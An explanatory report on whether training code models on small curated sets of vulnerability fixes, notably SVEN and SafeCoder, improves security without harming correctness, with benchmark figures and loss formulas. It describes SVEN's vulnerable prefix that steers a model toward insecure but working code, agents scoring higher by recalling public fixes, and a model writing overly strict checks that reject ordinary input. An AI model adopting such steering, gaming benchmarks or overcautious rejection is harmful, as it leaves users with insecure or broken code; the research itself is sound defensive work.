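# Can a small curated set of vulnerability fixes make a code model more secure without making it less correct?

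## Vulnerable code from language models: what it is and how often it occurs

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs, either by continuing a file a programmer has started or by answering a request in plain English. Much of the code these models write works but contains a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker read data, change it or take over the machine. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to reduce these flaws by training models further on a few hundred to a few thousand vulnerability fixes. A vulnerability fix, or fix pair, consists of the code before and after a change that removed a security flaw. Fixes are attractive training data because programmers have already found and repaired the flaws, and open-source projects keep public records of the repairs. It is still unclear how much this training improves security and whether the model still writes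 working programs afterwards.

### How a model comes to write an insecure program

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a few characters of code. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far, and the software picks one and appends it. Developers train the model on a very large body of existing code by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the token that came next in that code more probable.

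That procedure does not separate good code from bad. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* that the model produces the most likely completion of a prompt, which is not necessarily the best by any standard, including security. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) note in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* that public code contains both secure and insecure habits, and models learn both.

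Suppose a website looks up a visitor by name. A Python program can build the database command by joining strings, or it can leave a placeholder in the command and pass the name separately:

```python
# before the fix: string concatenation
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# after the fix: parameterised query
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
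```

In the first version, the visitor's text becomes part of the command. Someone who types `' OR '1'='1` turns the condition into `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every row, so the query returns the whole table of users. This attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language of database commands. In the parameterised version, the database treats everything the visitor types, including quotation marks, as a value to compare. For an ordinary name, both versions return the same rows. They differ only in a few tokens after `name = `, and a model tends to continue with whichever form best matches the code before it.

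The two versions together make a fix pair. Many real fixes are about this small. Livshits (2026) observes in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that most fixes in PatchDB, a public collection, are one or two lines long. But the average security fix was about 30 lines in the open-source projects that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used to build the coding tasks in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of software flaws that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each numbered entry is a vulnerability class. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-089. The entries form a tree, from general ones such as CWE-20 (improper input validation) down to narrow variants, and the same lines of code can fall under several. Pearce and colleagues describe a shopping-list program in C that reads a number from the user and reserves memory for that many items without checking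 the number. They count five entries that apply. A result "for CWE-20" therefore depends on which entry the researchers chose to look for.

To find such flaws in thousands of programs, researchers use a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. The usual choice is GitHub's CodeQL; Bandit is a simpler analyser for Python. A CodeQL query for SQL injection checks whether text from outside the program, such as web form input, can reach a database call as part of the command. It would flag the concatenated version above and pass the parameterised one. An analyser finds only the flaws its queries describe and sometimes raises false alarms, and some flaws depend on code elsewhere in the project. Pearce and colleagues had to check several classes of flaw by hand because they lacked suitable queries.

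### Measuring security and correctness

Most of the training experiments report a security rate, which is the share of generated programs that parse or compile in which the analyser finds no target flaw. It does not measure whether a program does its task, so a function that ignores the request and returns an empty list counts as secure.

For correctness the standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes the functional tests. Researchers generate n programs for a problem, count the c that pass, and compute

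pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n are all failures. With five programs of which two pass, pass@1 is 1 − 3/5, or 40%, and pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

OpenAI researchers introduced this formula in 2021 along with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with unit tests. HumanEval became the usual check that a model has not lost its general ability to program, but it does not test security. A study that reports a security rate on one set of prompts and pass@k on another does not show how many programs are both correct and secure. Secure-pass@1 measures how often a single attempt produces a program that is both. An evaluation that scores both properties on the same program is called a joint test.

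### Ways of training a model further

Full fine-tuning continues training the model on new data and may change every weight. It can change the model's behaviour more thoroughly than other fine-tuning methods, but it needs a lot of memory, and training on a small dataset can weaken abilities that the data does not cover.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product BA to W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B with an inner dimension of 16 have about 131,000 together.

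Prefix tuning also keeps the weights fixed. It trains a short sequence of vectors and places them before the prompt, where they act like extra context for every later token. A developer can use a prefix for secure code and remove it when it is not wanted.

Unlike all of these, instruction tuning is named for its training data, which pairs requests with good answers so that the model learns to follow instructions. Developers can do it with full fine-tuning or LoRA. Chat assistants go through this stage, so it is a natural place to mix in examples of secure code.

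### How often models write vulnerable code

Pearce and colleagues drew attention to the problem in August 2021, two months after GitHub released a preview of Copilot, its code-completion assistant. They wrote 89 scenarios, which are incomplete programs that can naturally be completed in a secure or insecure way, and requested up to 25 completions of each from Copilot. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

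The main part of the study covered 18 classes from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, with three scenarios for each class. Of the 1,084 valid programs, 477 contained the flaw being tested, which gives a security rate of 56%. Among C programs, 50% were vulnerable, compared with 38% of Python programs. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios. In the three SQL injection scenarios, 8 of 12, 12 of 25 and 13 of 20 programs were vulnerable.

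The share of vulnerable programs varied widely by scenario. All 21 C programs that listed a directory let an attacker run operating-system commands, while none of the 18 programs that restricted a web redirect to one domain had the flaw under test. Small changes to the prompt also mattered. When asked to check whether a web user was a moderator, Copilot wrote passwords or similar credentials into the code in 11 of 22 programs. When the prompt already loaded the database credentials from the environment, which is good practice, the count fell to 1 of 22. Pearce and colleagues suggest that good code tends to appear near other good code in the training data. If they are right, the model had already learned the secure pattern, and the surrounding text determined whether it used it. This is encouraging for training on a small set of fixes, which might only need to make an existing pattern more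 probable.

The researchers built the scenarios to invite flaws, so the 40% is not the share of vulnerable code in everyday use of Copilot. But they marked the programs leniently, checking each for only one class of vulnerability and passing unfinished code unless it was definitely vulnerable. They did not test whether the programs worked.

Later studies report widely varying rates. Livshits cites work by Yan and colleagues in which models wrote vulnerable Python at rates between 9.8% and 42.1%. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2024), a literature review since updated to cover work into early 2026, does not compare rates across studies because their tasks, datasets and set-ups differ too much. It did find agreement on the kinds of flaw. Of 21 studies that identified vulnerabilities in generated code, 17 reported injection flaws, a category that includes SQL injection.

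Joint tests give a better picture of the models of 2026, though the results depend heavily on the size of the task. CWEval has 119 short tasks in five languages, with executable tests for function and for security. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) ran it with no security instruction in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, wrote a program that was both correct and secure 81.2% of the time, and nearly all its working programs were secure. Four smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, did so 48.6% to 54.6% of the time, and 29.2% of their working programs failed the security tests.

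Whole web applications are harder to secure. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) combined 28 kinds of server application with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks, and ran real exploits against the finished applications. In its original experiments, exploits succeeded against about half of the correct programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) ran the 28 scenarios in one framework, again with no security reminder, and exploits broke 9 of the 26 applications that worked. In two further runs with a coding agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands over many steps, exploits broke 7 of 23 and 6 of 24. With so few applications per run, one more or one fewer broken application changes the rate by about four percentage points.

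The lowest scores come from work inside large existing projects. Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark, SusVibes, from vulnerability fixes. For each task, they took a Python project as it stood just before a security fix, deleted the feature that contained the flaw, and asked an agent to rewrite the feature from a description of what it should do. They used the tests that came with the original fix as security tests. They kept a task only if the vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both. The 186 tasks cover 79 classes of vulnerability, and the projects average 236,000 lines.

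Claude 4 Sonnet (2025), running in the SWE-agent framework, completed 57.0% of the tasks correctly and 11.8% both correctly and securely. One of its failures concerned a password check in Django, a widely used web framework. The agent's version returned immediately when an account had no usable password, whereas the secure version runs a dummy check so that every response takes about the same time. An attacker could measure the difference to find out which usernames exist. The function returns the right answer in every case, so a functional test would not detect the flaw.

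Scores on these tasks have risen quickly since. Endor Labs, a security company that sells a tool for coding agents, maintains an extended version of 200 tasks. On its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* leaderboard, the best system by the end of May 2026 wrote correct and secure code for 24.0% of tasks. By September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 37.4%, according to *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives 34.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a slightly lower 36.9% for Fable 5.1. Endor Labs asked the agents to follow good security practice, so these results don't show how they perform without that instruction.

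| Test | System | Correct | Correct and secure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, short tasks | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.7% | 81.2% | Al Mamun and Uddin |
| CWEval, short tasks | four open-weight models | 70.4–76.5% | 48.6–54.6% | Al Mamun and Uddin |
| SusVibes, large projects | Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | Zhao and colleagues |
| SusVibes, extended | GPT-6 Astra with Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | Compagna |
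| SusVibes, extended | Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | Compagna |

More than half of the working code from the two newest systems in the table was still insecure. Some of it may have been marked insecure only because a security test based on one historical fix can require details that another sound solution would lack. Zhao and colleagues reviewed all their tests by hand for this reason, and Endor Labs leaves the strictest tasks out of its scores. But the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which was constructed differently, gives a similar result. It has 450 tasks in seven languages, made from 150 real vulnerabilities and ranging from a single function to a whole source tree. The best of six leading agents produced correct and secure code for 25% of them.

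Memorisation, by contrast, raises scores, because the historical fixes are public and a model may have seen them in training. Endor Labs looks for solutions that an agent recalled or looked up and removes them. This correction lowered Claude Opus 5's secure score from 46.4% to 32.4%. The risk is greater for anyone who trains a model on public vulnerability fixes and then tests it on public vulnerabilities.

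### The question in testable form

In the basic experiment, researchers train a copy of a model on the fixes, give the original and the copy the same prompts under the same settings, and compare the programs. The gain is the difference in security rate, in percentage points. Its reliability depends more on the number of scenarios than on the number of programs. In the Copilot data, for example, all 21 programs failed in one scenario and none of 18 failed in another. When results are this uniform within a scenario, further samples from the same prompt add little information, and a change in the trained model's usual output in two or three scenarios can shift the average considerably.

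An average can also hide which flaws went away. Some fixes replace one call with another. For example, a programmer can use the harmless JSON format instead of `pickle`, a Python library that can run an attacker's code while loading data. Other fixes add a check, such as whether an index is within the bounds of an array. Siddiq and colleagues separate the two kinds in their work on automatic repair, and found that models rarely revised code that needed a different call. Training on fixes could well work for only one kind, and it might or might not help with classes of flaw that are absent from the training set.

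Prompting a model to write more secure code can make the code less correct. One CWEval task calls for a JavaScript function that stores values in the header of a web response. With a plain prompt, Qwen3-Coder-30B, one of the open-weight models that Al Mamun and Uddin tested, never checked for line breaks, so an attacker could insert extra header lines. When the prompt included descriptions of relevant weaknesses, the model wrote a check so strict that the function rejected an ordinary list of preferred languages, and four of five attempts failed the functional tests. Training could make a model overcautious in the same way, and a security rate would show only an improvement.

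Finally, any gain from training should be compared with at least the untrained model. A developer could also put a security instruction in the prompt, run an analyser on the output and ask for repairs, or wait for a better model. Endor Labs ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with the same agent software. The share of solutions that were both correct and secure rose from 20.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 34.1% with GPT-6 Astra, and the share of working solutions that were secure rose from about 30% to about 42%. Training on a small set of fixes has to offer more than these alternatives do, or offer similar gains to people who cannot use the largest models.

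## The first experiment: 803 hand-checked fixes (SVEN)

In *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev (2023) of ETH Zurich trained code models on 803 vulnerability fixes they had checked by hand, a method they named SVEN. It raised one model's security rate from 59.1% to 92.3% but lowered its pass@1 on HumanEval by 2.3 percentage points.

SVEN uses prefix tuning to train two prefixes together for each model, one that steers it towards secure code and one towards vulnerable code. A developer who wants safer output attaches only the secure prefix. The vulnerable prefix shows how much less secure an attacker could make a model's programs while keeping them working, and it also serves as a counterexample for the secure prefix during training.

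### Choosing the fixes

The fixes came from three public collections of commits, which are recorded sets of changes to a project. CrossVul and Big-Vul start from CVE records, the public register of vulnerabilities found in particular products, and most of their code is in C or C++. VUDENC's creators found its Python code by searching GitHub for commit messages with certain keywords. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev did not use other datasets that covered only two or four projects or types of flaw, because people use code completion for all kinds of programs.

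Many of the commits were unsuitable for training. Some fixed no vulnerability. VUDENC listed one commit as a repair of path traversal, a flaw that lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder, because its message contained the words "path" and "fix". The commit only changed a directory name in a list. Other commits, such as one in the malware scanner YARA, fixed a real flaw but also reorganised unrelated code. A model trained on that commit would learn the reorganisation as if it were part of the repair. Other genuine fixes made sense in only one project. A repair in tcpdump, a program for inspecting network traffic, consisted of a call to `ND_TCHECK_16BITS`, which exists only in tcpdump.

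The researchers judged that no automatic filter could catch these problems accurately, so they read the commits and extracted the useful function pairs themselves. They kept nine vulnerability classes. Each was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, had more than 40 usable fixes and could be tested automatically.

| Vulnerability class | Fix pairs | Language | Average length in lines |
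|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-089, SQL injection | 204 | Python | 18 |
| CWE-125, out-of-bounds read | 145 | C/C++ | 188 |
| CWE-078, operating-system command injection | 106 | mostly Python | 29 |
| CWE-476, null pointer dereference | 78 | C/C++ | 174 |
| CWE-416, use after free | 64 | C/C++ | 112 |
| CWE-022, path traversal | 57 | Python and C/C++ | 59 |
| CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | 56 | C/C++ | 199 |
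| CWE-079, cross-site scripting | 50 | mostly Python | 33 |
| CWE-190, integer overflow | 43 | C/C++ | 128 |

A quarter of the pairs are SQL injection fixes, and some classes have only about 50 examples. The researchers set aside a tenth of the data for validation, which left 720 for training. The C functions are long, so a typical fix changes a very small part of each one.

### Training on the changed code

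He and Vechev explain their training method with a cross-site scripting fix from the dataset. It changed one line of a short Python function:

```python
# before the fix
content = await self.content

# after the fix
content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)
```

The fix did not change the function's `return` line, which converts the text from Markdown, a simple formatting notation, into part of a web page. If a user puts a script in the text, the first version passes the script on, and it runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. In the second version, `markupsafe.escape` replaces characters such as `<` with harmless codes, so the browser displays the script as ordinary text.

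Only the added call affects security. The function header and the `return` line are the same in both versions. The researchers therefore gave each program a token mask, with a 1 for every changed token and a 0 for every other token. For the fixed program, they compared the two versions character by character, which puts the 1s on `markupsafe.escape(` and its closing bracket. The fix deleted nothing, so the same comparison would give the unfixed program only 0s. For unfixed programs, they instead marked every changed line in full, here `content = await self.content`.

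Training adjusts the prefixes to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. SVEN's loss has three parts. The language-modelling loss is

language-modelling loss = −Σₜ mₜ · log P(xₜ | context, c)

where xₜ is the token at position t, mₜ is its mask value, and the context is all the tokens before it. The symbol c stands for the prefix that matches the program: the secure prefix for a fixed program and the vulnerable prefix for an unfixed one. This is the usual training objective of a language model, restricted to changed tokens. In the example, it makes `markupsafe.escape(` more probable under the secure prefix and the original line more probable under the vulnerable prefix.

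The contrastive loss compares the two prefixes on the same tokens:

contrastive loss = −Σₜ mₜ · log [ P(xₜ | context, c) / ( P(xₜ | context, c) + P(xₜ | context, c′) ) ]

Here c′ is the opposite prefix. Suppose the token `markupsafe` has a probability of 0.3 under the secure prefix and 0.1 under the vulnerable one. The fraction is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. If training lowers the second probability to 0.02, the fraction rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.06. For the unfixed function, the prefixes swap roles, so the loss falls when the unsafe line becomes less probable under the secure prefix. This loss is the only part of the training that uses insecure code as a negative example for the secure prefix.

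The fraction depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Values of 0.003 and 0.001 would also give 0.75, although a model with those values would almost never write the call. The language-modelling loss is still needed to raise the probability itself.

The third part is meant to preserve the model's ability to write working programs:

KL loss = Σₜ (1 − mₜ) · KL( P(· | context, c) ‖ P(· | context) )

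KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(v) · log(P(v)/Q(v)) over every token v in the vocabulary, and it is zero when P and Q are identical. SVEN uses it to compare the model's predictions with and without the prefix. The factor 1 − mₜ limits the comparison to unchanged tokens, such as those in the function header and the `return` line in the example.

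This protects correctness indirectly. Training keeps individual predictions close to the original model's on code that people have already written, and it never runs a program.

The complete formula is

total loss = language-modelling loss + contrast weight × contrastive loss + KL weight × KL loss

Within one program, the KL loss does not conflict with the other two losses because, as He and Vechev point out, they apply to different tokens. The losses can still conflict across the two versions of a pair. In the example, the words `content =` are unmarked in the fixed version, so the KL loss keeps their probability under the secure prefix near its original value. In the unfixed version they belong to a marked line, so the contrastive loss lowers the same probability. The balance between the two losses' weights therefore matters even for harmless tokens.

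### Why a small dataset might be enough

The researchers had three reasons to expect that about 800 pairs would be enough. First, the model already knows how to write code, and training only shifts its choice among possible continuations. A program that detects or repairs vulnerabilities would have to learn a new task and would need more examples. Second, training changes very few numbers, so it needs less data. The prefixes for the three sizes of CodeGen, the main model in the study, were 5, 8 and 12 vectors long and added about 0.1% to the number of parameters. Third, the prefix draws on what the model has already learned about code, and earlier work on other language tasks had found that such prefixes train well on little data.

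This reasoning assumes that the model can already write the secure version. Pearce and colleagues' results with Copilot suggested that it can, since good code in the prompt made secure completions more common. But when He and Vechev put the comment "The following code is secure" in CodeGen's prompt, they found that it gave no control over security. CodeGen is a completion model that was not trained to follow instructions, so the same comment might work better with a chat assistant.

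The quality of the pairs also seems to have mattered, because a prefix trained on about 19 times as many unchecked pairs did worse on both security and correctness.

### How the researchers tested security

He and Vechev adapted 24 of the Copilot scenarios from Pearce and colleagues. They used six to develop the method and kept 18 for the final test, two for each of the nine classes. The training fixes came from real projects and the scenarios were written by hand, so the training code and test code came from different sources.

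The SVEN paper rearranged the scenarios' prompts because CodeGen can only continue from the end of a file, whereas Copilot had filled a gap in the middle. It also reworded some prompts to describe the task better, and dropped a null-pointer scenario whose prompt always led the models to write insecure code. Three scenarios on command injection and path traversal moved from C to Python, because most of SVEN's fixes for those vulnerabilities were in Python. The switch to Python made the test more like the training data and may have increased the measured gain.

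For each scenario, the model wrote 25 completions at a temperature of 0.4. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens, and at low values it nearly always picks the most probable one. The researchers removed duplicates and programs that did not compile or parse, then ran a CodeQL query for the target flaw on the rest and calculated the security rate. While preparing the test, they found errors in two official CodeQL queries, and the CodeQL developers confirmed the errors.

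They repeated the procedure with ten random seeds, producing 4,500 completions for each model. The seeds changed only the sampling, so the confidence intervals don't cover the variation from retraining the prefix or choosing other scenarios. The overall rate is the average of the 18 scenario rates, so a single scenario that goes from always insecure to always secure raises the overall rate by 5.6 percentage points.

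### What happened to the security rate

The secure prefix raised the security rate of the 2.7-billion-parameter version of CodeGen by 33.2 points, to 92.3%. That is equivalent to six of the 18 scenarios changing from completely insecure to completely secure. More than half of the gain came from four Python scenarios on command injection and cross-site scripting. The versions with 350 million and 6.1 billion parameters both rose from about 60% to above 85%.

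The security rate leaves out programs that fail to compile or parse, so a prefix could raise the rate by making more of the insecure programs fail. This did not happen with CodeGen-2.7B, where about 20 of the 450 completions in each run failed without the prefix and about 17 failed with it.

The vulnerable prefix lowered the security rate by 22 to 25 points, to 36.8% for CodeGen-2.7B. The same data could therefore make the model's code more secure or less secure, which suggests that the training had captured something about security.

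Changing the temperature made little difference to the original model's security rate. With the secure prefix, lower temperatures gave clearly higher security rates. At a temperature of 0.1, every completion was secure in 16 of the 18 scenarios. The most probable continuation had usually become secure, and most of the remaining flaws appeared when the model sampled less probable tokens.

The effect also held when the prompt changed. Pearce and colleagues had found that small edits to one SQL injection scenario changed how often Copilot wrote insecure code. The SVEN experiment used 17 versions of that scenario, including one with an insecure database function before the code to be completed. CodeGen's security rate varied across versions, but with the secure prefix it was 100% in all of them. SQL injection had the most training examples of any vulnerability class, so this result may not extend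 to the others.

The researchers repeated the experiment with two other completion models, InCoder (6.7 billion parameters) and SantaCoder (1.3 billion), and found that SVEN controlled security in both. They tested only six of the nine classes, because SantaCoder often wrote C code that did not compile.

### How slight the "slight reductions" were

To measure correctness, He and Vechev ran HumanEval with and without the secure prefix. They tried four temperatures and reported the best score for each value of k.

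| Model | pass@1 | Relative change | pass@10 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 6.7 → 6.0 | −10% | 11.0 → 10.4 | −5% |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 14.0 → 11.7 | −16% | 26.0 → 24.7 | −5% |
| CodeGen-6.1B | 18.6 → 16.9 | −9% | 29.7 → 29.4 | −1% |
| InCoder | 15.7 → 16.8 | +7% | 27.9 → 27.2 | −3% |
| SantaCoder | 13.8 → 13.2 | −4% | 24.4 → 22.8 | −7% |

He and Vechev write that the CodeGen scores show "only slight reductions in some cases" and consider them acceptable given the gain in security. The reductions are slight in percentage points, but these models solved few problems to begin with, so losing two points from a score of 14 is a large relative drop. On a single attempt, CodeGen-2.7B, the model behind the headline security result, solved an average of about 23 of the 164 problems without the prefix and 19 with it, a loss of about one in six correct solutions.

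The loss shrinks as the number of attempts grows. For CodeGen-2.7B, pass@100 fell only from 41.6 to 41.0. The model could still solve nearly all the same problems, but it succeeded less often on each attempt. Someone who accepts the first suggestion would notice the drop more than someone who generates many programs and tests them.

The HumanEval scores have no confidence intervals, and a difference of four problems in one model could be partly due to chance. But a small real loss is more likely than none, because pass@10 fell in all five models and pass@1 fell in four, with an average relative change in pass@1 of about −7%.

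Some of the drop in correctness seems to come from steering the model at all, not just from extra security checks. CodeGen-2.7B's pass@1 also fell, from 14.0 to 12.5, with the vulnerable prefix, which makes such checks rarer.

### Trading security against correctness

He and Vechev then varied the two weights in the loss for CodeGen-2.7B, measuring correctness by pass@10 at a temperature of 0.4. When they raised the contrast weight from 0.25 to 4, security improved and correctness held steady. Above 4, security remained good, but the model solved significantly fewer HumanEval problems.

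Raising the KL weight had the opposite effect. At 0.1, the weight did little to stop the prefix from changing the model's predictions on ordinary code, and correctness suffered. As the weight rose towards 1.6, security remained high and correctness improved, though not to the model's original score. Above 1.6, correctness was preserved, but the constraint was strong enough to weaken the prefix's effect on security.

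The researchers chose 4 for the contrast weight and 1.6 for the KL weight. The published result therefore reflects one tradeoff between security and correctness, and someone who cared more about correctness could choose different weights. The contrast weight had a fairly wide range of good settings, and a sixteenfold increase did no visible harm to correctness. The KL weight needed more careful tuning. It was 1.6 for the two smaller CodeGen models, 2.0 for the largest, and 3.2 for InCoder and SantaCoder, so anyone applying SVEN to a new model would probably have to search for a suitable value again.

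He and Vechev also compared their mixed token masks with three simpler choices: marking only changed characters in both versions, marking whole changed lines in both, and marking every token in the program. The mixed masks worked best, and marking every token worked worst. The researchers conclude that separating changed code from unchanged code is critical for controlling security.

However, the comparison with fully marked programs changes two things at once. The model trains on irrelevant code, and it has no KL loss to keep it near its original behaviour, because the factor 1 − mₜ is zero when every mask value is 1. The line and character versions keep the KL loss, so their weaker results are better evidence that the exact placement of the mask matters.

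### Whether the secure programs worked

Unlike HumanEval, the security scenarios involve writing code that queries a database, serves a web page or manages memory in C. They have no functional tests, so the study cannot show how many of the secure programs met the prompt's requirements. The security rates also come from a temperature of 0.4, while the HumanEval scores come from whichever of four temperatures gave the best result.

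The cross-site scripting fix shows how a change can make code more secure but less correct. In Markdown, a line that begins with `>` is a quotation. The fixed function escapes the text before converting it, which turns `>` into `&gt;`, so the converter no longer recognises the quotation. The page is safe from scripts but displays some legitimate text incorrectly. An analyser looking for cross-site scripting would pass the function, and no HumanEval problem would reveal the fault.

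One of the generated programs raises a similar doubt. In a C scenario, the model must convert decimal numbers to text. The original model often reserved ten characters and used a format that can produce up to 47, which can overwrite neighbouring memory. With the secure prefix, it wrote a program that reserved 100 characters and kept only three decimal places. The prompt doesn't specify how many places to keep, so without a functional test for that scenario, we can't tell whether this is a sensible answer or an unwanted loss of precision.

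Many of the other examples in the study look like normal, useful code, such as a parameterised database query or a check that memory allocation succeeded. The HumanEval results are also some evidence that the prefix did not do severe general damage. But a model with a modest loss on HumanEval can have a larger loss on security-related tasks, because the prefix changes its behaviour most in that kind of code. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) scored the same programs for correctness and security, and found that SVEN raised the security rate of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 69.4% to 80.9% but lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure from 57.6% to 49.4%.

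## 465 automatically collected fixes mixed into instruction tuning (SafeCoder)

SVEN's 803 fixes took a lot of manual checking and covered only Python and C/C++, and its prefixes steered completion models rather than assistants that follow instructions. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) tried to remove these limits with SafeCoder, a method that mixes fixes collected automatically from GitHub into instruction tuning. Security rates rose to about 90% in all six models they trained, and they describe the gain as "security-for-free". Later researchers often compare their methods with SafeCoder, which *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) calls the field's "de facto standard".

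Ordinary instruction tuning does little for security. He et al. tested four instruction-tuned models and found security rates between 55% and 63%. One of them, OctoCoder, scored only 60.5% despite having trained on general code changes from GitHub, so training on many before-and-after pairs of ordinary code does not seem to be enough. A general security instruction in the prompt added less than five points to any model's rate.

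### Collecting fixes without reading them

The collection started from more than 145 million commits in public GitHub projects. A first filter kept commits whose messages contained keywords for one of the chosen vulnerability classes. It also discarded commits that changed more than 40 lines or more than two files, because large changes usually include new features or reorganised code.

Keywords alone are unreliable, as VUDENC's renamed directory showed, so SafeCoder ran CodeQL on the whole project as it stood before and after each commit. It accepted a commit as a fix for a vulnerability class if CodeQL found at least one flaw of that class before the commit and none after it.

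| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Commits in public GitHub projects | over 145 million |
| After the keyword and size filters | 150,000 commits |
| CodeQL could analyse the project | 25,000 commits |
| Flaw present before the commit and absent after it | 1,211 samples |
| After rebalancing and cleaning | 465 fix pairs |

CodeQL could not analyse five out of six projects, usually because of missing libraries. Only 4.9% of the rest passed the before-and-after check. Some of the other 95% may still have been real fixes, since CodeQL may have missed the original flaw or found another of the same class elsewhere in the project. The pipeline produces cleaner labels but discards many real fixes.

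Two classes dominated the 1,211 samples, so the researchers reduced them. They also removed a few samples that CodeQL had probably misjudged. The null-pointer samples from GitHub were too similar to one another, so the researchers replaced them with ten others. The rest of the 465 final pairs, about 455, came from the pipeline.

The final set covers 23 vulnerability classes in six languages: 146 pairs in Python, 113 in JavaScript, 82 in Ruby, 53 in C or C++, 45 in Go and 26 in Java. Cross-site scripting, SQL injection and unsafe deserialisation, in which a program loads data that can run an attacker's code, account for 45% of the pairs. Twelve classes have ten pairs or fewer, and the file permissions class has only one.

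Instruction tuning also needs a request for each program. GPT-4 wrote each request from the two versions of the function, with instructions to describe what both versions do in at most two sentences and leave out anything specific to security. Requests that asked for secure code could have taught the tuned model to write it only when asked.

The main experiments combined the 465 pairs with SVEN's hand-checked data, for a total of 1,268 pairs in 25 classes, and set aside a tenth for validation. SVEN's pairs make up 63% of the total. Adding the automatically collected pairs to SVEN's raised StarCoder-1B's security from 74.1% to 92.1%. The researchers report no run on the automatically collected pairs alone, so the results don't show whether they could replace the manual work.

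Using CodeQL to choose the data has two drawbacks. First, CodeQL doesn't test whether the program still works, so the pipeline keeps fixes that delete the dangerous operation as well as fixes that repair it. Second, CodeQL also scored the security tests, so a model trained on code that passes CodeQL might learn to write code that CodeQL doesn't flag, even when that code is unsafe. SVEN had less overlap between data selection and scoring because people labelled its data.

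### Two losses on the changed tokens

He and colleagues illustrate the training with a fix for weak encryption (CWE-326). The request asks for a Python function that generates an RSA key, a key for a widely used encryption method. The two answers differ in one number:

```python
# before the fix
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)

# after the fix
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)
```

Both versions produce keys that encrypt and decrypt correctly, but an attacker is more likely to break the shorter key. The recommended minimum is 2,048 bits.

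As in SVEN, a token mask limits training to the changed code, which in this example is `2048` in the secure answer and `1024` in the insecure one. Programs in the collected set average 367 tokens, about 9% of which are in the changed code.

The first loss rewards the secure tokens:

likelihood loss = −Σₜ mₜ · log P(sₜ | request, earlier tokens)

where sₜ is the token at position t of the secure program and mₜ is its mask value. The second is an unlikelihood loss, which penalises the insecure tokens:

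unlikelihood loss = −Σₜ mₜ · log(1 − P(vₜ | request, earlier tokens))

where vₜ is a token of the vulnerable program and mₜ comes from that program's own mask. The loss is near zero when the model gives the insecure token a low probability and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

Suppose each number is a single token and the model has just written `RSA.generate(bits=`. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, training might have this effect:

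| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of `2048` | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Probability of `1024` | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood loss | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| Unlikelihood loss | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 2.12 | 0.16 |

Before training, the model would write the weak key in most attempts. Afterwards it would do so in one attempt out of 20.

The unlikelihood loss penalizes `1024` directly, whereas the likelihood loss depends only on the probability of `2048`. Raising that probability leaves less for `1024`, but the likelihood loss doesn't measure how the remainder is divided. Suppose training has raised `2048` to 0.60, leaving 0.35 for `1024` and 0.05 for `4096`, an even stronger key. Swapping the last two probabilities would make the model much safer. The likelihood loss would stay at 0.51, while the unlikelihood loss would fall from 0.43 to 0.05.

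SVEN's contrastive loss compared a secure prefix with a vulnerable one. SafeCoder trains only one model, so its penalty depends on that model's probabilities.

SafeCoder creates its masks by comparing the insecure and fixed versions of the code token by token. When a fix only inserts code, this comparison marks nothing in the insecure version, so the unlikelihood loss has nothing to penalise. SVEN avoided this problem by marking whole lines.

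### Training for security and usefulness together

He and colleagues started from pretrained models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and taught them both skills in one run. They combined the security pairs with a much larger set of ordinary requests and answers and went through the mixture in random order:

1. Draw an example from the combined set.
2. If it is an ordinary request, apply the usual language-modelling loss to every token of the answer.
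3. If it is a security pair, apply the likelihood loss to the secure program and the unlikelihood loss to the vulnerable one, using the masks.
4. Adjust the model's weights and continue.

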